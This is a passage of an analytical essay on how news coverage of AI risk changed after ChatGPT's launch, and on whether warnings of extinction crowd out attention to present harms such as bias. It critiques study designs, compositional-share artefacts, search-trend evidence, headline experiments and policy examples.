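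These two studies cover the same year, so the time window cannot explain the difference between them, but it may explain why the Dutch results look calmer. In the headline study, anxiety began to fall in March 2023 in both national and regional papers. If fear rose in the first months and then levelled off, a study that began in January would capture little of the rise.

Over a longer period, other events can also affect coverage. Bárbara Mota studied 6,829 articles published in twelve newspapers between 2010 and 2024. According to a Freie Universität Berlin (2026) summary, coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, driven by debates about disinformation, elections and regulation. Those two years include 2024, when the United States, India and many other countries held national elections, so some of the increase might have happened without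 ChatGPT.

Coverage on popular websites became more fearful in one clear sense, since the two coders found a doubling too large to be due to chance. Most of the increase they describe concerned misuse and unspecified dangers, which is consistent with the move towards tangible risks on LessWrong. The direction of change in national newspapers is uncertain, and nothing in the Dutch data suggests a panic.

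### Why a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate a cause

Ryazanov and colleagues say their method does not establish causes, yet they also write that the clearest trends are almost certainly due to the release of ChatGPT. This is reasonable for the growth in coverage but much less secure for the growth in warnings, because their six months after the launch include the pause letter of March 2023, Sam Altman's Senate testimony and the first two days of coverage of the extinction statement. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, online coverage of ChatGPT only really picked up in January and February 2023, when BuzzFeed announced plans to use it and Microsoft and Google presented their own chatbots.

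A single average for the whole period cannot separate the effects of these events. Warning frames made up 0.08% of the total before the launch and 0.23% after it. Suppose 40% of the later text appeared before the pause letter and 60% after it. If warnings had stayed at 0.08% until the letter and then jumped to 0.33%, the average would be 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.23%. The published figure is therefore compatible with the launch having no immediate effect on warnings.

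The letter was partly a reaction to the success of ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4. Researchers might want to include it when studying everything that followed from the launch, but they would have to leave it out to learn whether the chatbot itself alarmed journalists.

Several image generators came out in the summer of 2022 and the press was already writing about them, so the period before the launch was not a quiet baseline either. The mix of websites also changed, as the mix of regional newspapers did in the headline study. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before the launch, and the five Indian sites published very little about AI until then. If these sites wrote more about danger than the others did, the average would rise even if no site had changed its tone.

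A better design would start with weekly figures. In an interrupted time series, the researcher estimates the trend before an event and checks whether the figures jump when it happens. With two events, a simple version is:

share in week t = a + b × t + c × L + d × P

L is 0 before ChatGPT's launch and 1 afterwards, and P is 0 before the pause letter and 1 afterwards. The number b is the existing trend, c is the jump at the launch, and d is the further jump at the letter. The 16 weeks between the two events are enough for a rough estimate of each jump. The researcher should then repeat the analysis with invented launch dates. If random weeks in September often show a jump as large as the one at the real launch, the real jump is weak evidence that ChatGPT changed the coverage.

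Even with weekly figures, a researcher cannot rule out a general change in the news without a comparison group. Other outlets cannot serve as that group, because ChatGPT reached them all at the same time, but articles about other technologies, such as gene editing, would be a reasonable choice. If danger appeared in 38% of AI articles before the launch and 45% after it, while the figure for other technologies rose from 30% to 34%, only three of the seven percentage points would be specific to AI. Measuring the change within each outlet before averaging would remove the effect of outlets that covered AI only after the launch.

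Comparing different kinds of AI article would help to show how ChatGPT's launch affected coverage. On most of the 18 websites, between half and three quarters of the later articles mention ChatGPT. If mentions of danger became more common only in those articles, the chatbot and its uses were probably the reason. If they also became more common in articles about medical scans or self-driving cars, journalists had probably become more wary of AI in general.

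A true experiment could test the separate question of whether fearful coverage makes readers fearful. A researcher could randomly assign people to read either alarming or neutral articles about AI for a month, and ask both groups about AI before and after. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the Dutch survey, that people choose their own newspapers.

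## Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

When warnings of extinction spread in 2023, many people who study AI's effects on society objected that the warnings drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, surveillance and fraud. Counting how much text discusses each kind of harm can test part of this claim, but the counts can also seem to confirm it when discussion of other harms hasn't been crowded out.

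### The case for crowding out

In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that politicians and the public can follow only so many issues, so attention to one possible future takes attention away from another future or a present problem. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) adds that people look to each other to decide what deserves attention, so a few prominent warnings could shift everyone's focus. Bareis and colleagues also found that almost none of the 81 papers discussed the political and material conditions of AI, such as who owns the infrastructure, so officials who learn about AI from this literature will read little about corporate power.

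A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* argues that talk of all-powerful machines encourages investment, weakens the case for regulating the industry and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social consequences, has posted part of the editorial.

Some critics go further and call the warnings a strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. The article argues that AI companies instead point to a much larger future danger, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they are building.

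### The reply

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers the *Nature* editorial with a rule from risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, Price uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. Many leading AI scientists put the chance of catastrophe far above that. On this view, extinction deserves some attention even if other concerns get a little less. Price also doubts that other concerns need to get less, because regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk and decisions made now limit what they can do later.

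In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the critics' argument that talk of extinction increases investment, gives executives control of the policy debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms. They find that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, where they usually played risks down.

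They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some distraction is possible. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction, so a government with a limited budget may have to choose between the two. Risto Uuk, one of the team, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check their conclusion, but the three questions are good regardless of who asks them.

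Limited attention does not prove that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of other AI harms. A newspaper that prints another article about extinction has to leave something out, but that could be a report on house prices rather than an article about another AI harm. Concern about AI as a whole can grow at the expense of other subjects.

### Shares that must add up to 100%

If a researcher reports each harm as a percentage of all harms mentioned, a surge in one will always look like a loss for the rest. Here is an invented example:

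| Mentions in the news | Month before a warning | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 50 (10%) | 305 (38%) |
| Bias | 200 (40%) | 220 (28%) |
| Job loss | 250 (50%) | 275 (34%) |
| Total | 500 | 800 |

Mentions of bias and job loss each rose by 10%, but each topic's share of mentions fell by almost a third. A chart of those shares would seem to show talk of extinction crowding out the other two topics.

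Correlations have the same problem. Suppose *k* shares always add up to 100%, each varies by the same amount (a variance of *σ*²), and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*. Because the total never changes, its variance must be zero:

*kσ*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*ρσ*² = 0, so *ρ* = −1/(*k* − 1)

With four concerns, *ρ* is −0.33. A researcher who found that correlation between the shares of extinction and misuse might report that one displaces the other, even though the arithmetic alone would produce it.

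The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports of AI harms into 14 themes and classes each theme's share of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. A "declining" theme may still get more reports every year. According to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk about the OECD's monitoring system, the number of reported incidents is rising, but their rate relative to all detected AI events is stable.

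Conference papers are a real example of how much the choice of total matters. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They argue that "AI safety", which focuses on catastrophic risk, has overshadowed "AI ethics", which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
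|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | about 35 (0.5%) | about 1,290 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics as a share of the two fields combined | 90% | 48% |

Safety overtook ethics, but the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled and their share of all papers rose slightly. Only the last row looks like displacement. Papers about neither field were the ones that lost share, falling from about 95% of the total to 88%.

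These counts cannot rule out that ethics would have grown even faster if safety had not attracted researchers and money. "Safety" here also covers far more than extinction, including misuse and research on how models work. The software had to put each paper in a single class, so a paper on both ethics and safety counted toward only one.

Silva and Oduro have better evidence for a different complaint, that safety research rarely deals with racial harm. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none is mainly about it. This omission would be worth knowing about even if the new field had taken nothing from the old one.

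### What news coverage would have to show

To support the crowding-out claim, a researcher would have to show that the number of stories about other harms fell, or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have. This change should follow surges in extinction coverage, such as those after the pause letter and the extinction statement. The researcher would also have to rule out other causes. For example, stories about deepfakes may decline because an election has ended, and stories about bias may decline because a scandal is no longer news.

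Journalists can also neglect present harms for reasons unrelated to extinction. The Reuters Institute article on AI hype cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who argues that some journalists divert attention from discrimination and environmental damage by emphasizing extinction. But the same article also cites research finding that AI coverage is largely led by industry. If reporters mostly follow product launches, discrimination could go uncovered even in a month with no stories about extinction.

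Rising interest in AI can hide displacement because it increases coverage of every concern at once. To control for this interest, the number of AI articles that mention no harm, such as product reviews, would be better than the total number of AI articles, because it tracks general interest without including the concerns being compared. Controlling for the total brings back the adding-up problem, since more articles on extinction must then mean fewer on something else.

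The ratio between mentions of two other harms can also help detect crowding out. In the invented example, there are 0.8 mentions of bias for every mention of job loss both before and after the warning. If extinction stories mainly replaced stories about bias, this ratio would fall during each surge. It would not change if they reduced mentions of both harms by the same proportion.

The test needs a lot of text. Suppose a group of newspapers normally publishes 100 articles a week on bias, and chance alone moves that number by about 10. A researcher could not distinguish a 10% drop in a single week from chance. Over ten surge weeks, the researcher would expect 1,000 articles with chance variation of about 32, so a 10% drop, or 100 articles, would stand out.

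No published study appears to have run such a test on news text, and Anthis and colleagues describe the body of large-scale research on AI discourse as still relatively small. The existing counts give only hints. Existential risks made up about 3.5% of the harms that Allaham and colleagues found in news from 27 countries, so they cannot have displaced much coverage of other harms over the whole period, though they could have for a few weeks. On popular websites, reports of misuse grew during the same months as the warnings about extinction.

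### Searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on evidence that Grunewald gathered in 2023 on policy, web searches and funding. Grunewald modelled how searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics, people and organisations, controlling for interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and 0.1 in searches for AI ethics. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, rose by 0.4 standard deviations, and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. For the other ten, the estimates were consistent with no effect.

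If talk of extinction distracted people from other harms in general, it would not produce two falls and two rises. But the model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald acknowledged is unrealistic. Most searches for copyright also have nothing to do with AI.

The funding data point against crowding out more clearly, although they cover few organisations. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the foundation gave it $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so the second one may have been decided before the warnings. A slow shift of money towards work on extinction risk would also not have shown up by the end of 2023.

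### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

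Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

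| Rating of immediate harms | Change in first or second experiment | Change in third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. Because the team had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, it adjusted the p-values for the number of tests, and only the increase of 0.18 remained clearly significant. The one sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, had an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

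The third experiment did not reproduce that fall. But the two impact results were about equally precise, and averaging them gives a drop of roughly 0.16 points with a margin of error of about 0.2, so a large distraction is unlikely but a small one is possible. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That wording fits the data better than the flat denial in the paper's title.

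The experiment also leaves out part of the critics' concern, because its existential headlines were extra reading. In a newspaper, they may take the place of an article about bias, and a reader who never sees that article cannot become concerned by it. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also different from following months of coverage.

Participants can also rate every harm as highly worrying. Someone might rate bias at 8 both before and after reading about extinction, yet sign a petition about extinction instead of one about bias. A study could ask participants to divide £10 between a charity working on bias and one working on extinction, but it would need a third option, such as keeping the money or giving it to a charity unrelated to AI. Without one, any gain for one charity would automatically be a loss for the other.

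### From readers to governments

Even if talk of extinction clearly displaced coverage of present harms in newspapers, that would not show that the public had lost interest in those harms. Readers skip articles, and in the Dutch survey, exposure to negative coverage of ChatGPT had no detectable effect on opinions.

Prominent warnings may also have influenced the public less than either side assumes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 and saw little strong evidence that the warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the extinction statement in May 2023 but stayed very low, and the Bletchley summit made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of a 16-year-old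 who had confided in a chatbot.

This is weak evidence that there was no effect. Google Trends sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match, so it doesn't show the number of searches. If searches for "AI suicide" peaked at 10,000, a tripling of searches for "AI regulation" from 50 to 150 would move the line from 0.5 to 1.5, which looks flat. People who wanted rules may also have searched for other terms, such as "AI Act" or "AI laws". Trippenbach and colleagues call the search data "illustrative but limited".

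When search interest in AI and suicide surged in August 2025, searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little. Attention to a concrete harm and to extinction grew together, at least in that month.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the person picked the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

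The method measures only relative appeal, so a message about extinction could persuade many people and still finish last. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular one about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme. The test is reasonable evidence that campaigners will persuade more people with messages about jobs than with messages about extinction, but it does not show that warnings of extinction reduce concern about other harms. The team works for campaigning and policy organisations that want stronger rules against both catastrophic and everyday risks, so it had no obvious reason to make extinction messages look weak, although the result does favour the strategy the team recommends.

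If the public paid little attention to extinction, warnings about it cannot have taken much public attention from other harms, but the warnings could still have changed policy. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions have more influence over policy when the public does not treat an issue as a priority.

Kayser-Bril offers evidence of such a change. Neither a 2016 American government document nor a 2021 European Commission document listed societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. Within months, she was pushing to weaken the AI Act. But the documents show only that a new risk was added, not that any earlier one was dropped. Companies also had financial reasons to oppose the Act, regardless of any talk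 of extinction.

Both sides cite California's bill SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the most advanced models. Bareis and colleagues treat it as a sign that fear of extinction was shaping policy. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it left out smaller specialised models, and that he signed several laws on deepfakes and other fake content. Legislators spent time on the bill but still acted on a present harm.

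President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as catastrophic risks. The Bletchley summit a few days later better supports the critics, since three of its four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers. Its organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Whether this was a sensible division of labour or crowding out depends on whether those bodies do the work.

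The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but has since said publicly that it was wrong. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him distinguishing distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby governments. He thinks that neither has happened, and that since Biden's order the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's work even though they are reluctant to cooperate.

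The essay itself makes the reverse accusation, that campaigns about present harms have made politicians less willing to listen to warnings of extinction, but it offers no data. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could test for a similar effect on the public, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. Their published analysis, however, concentrates on whether reading about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms.
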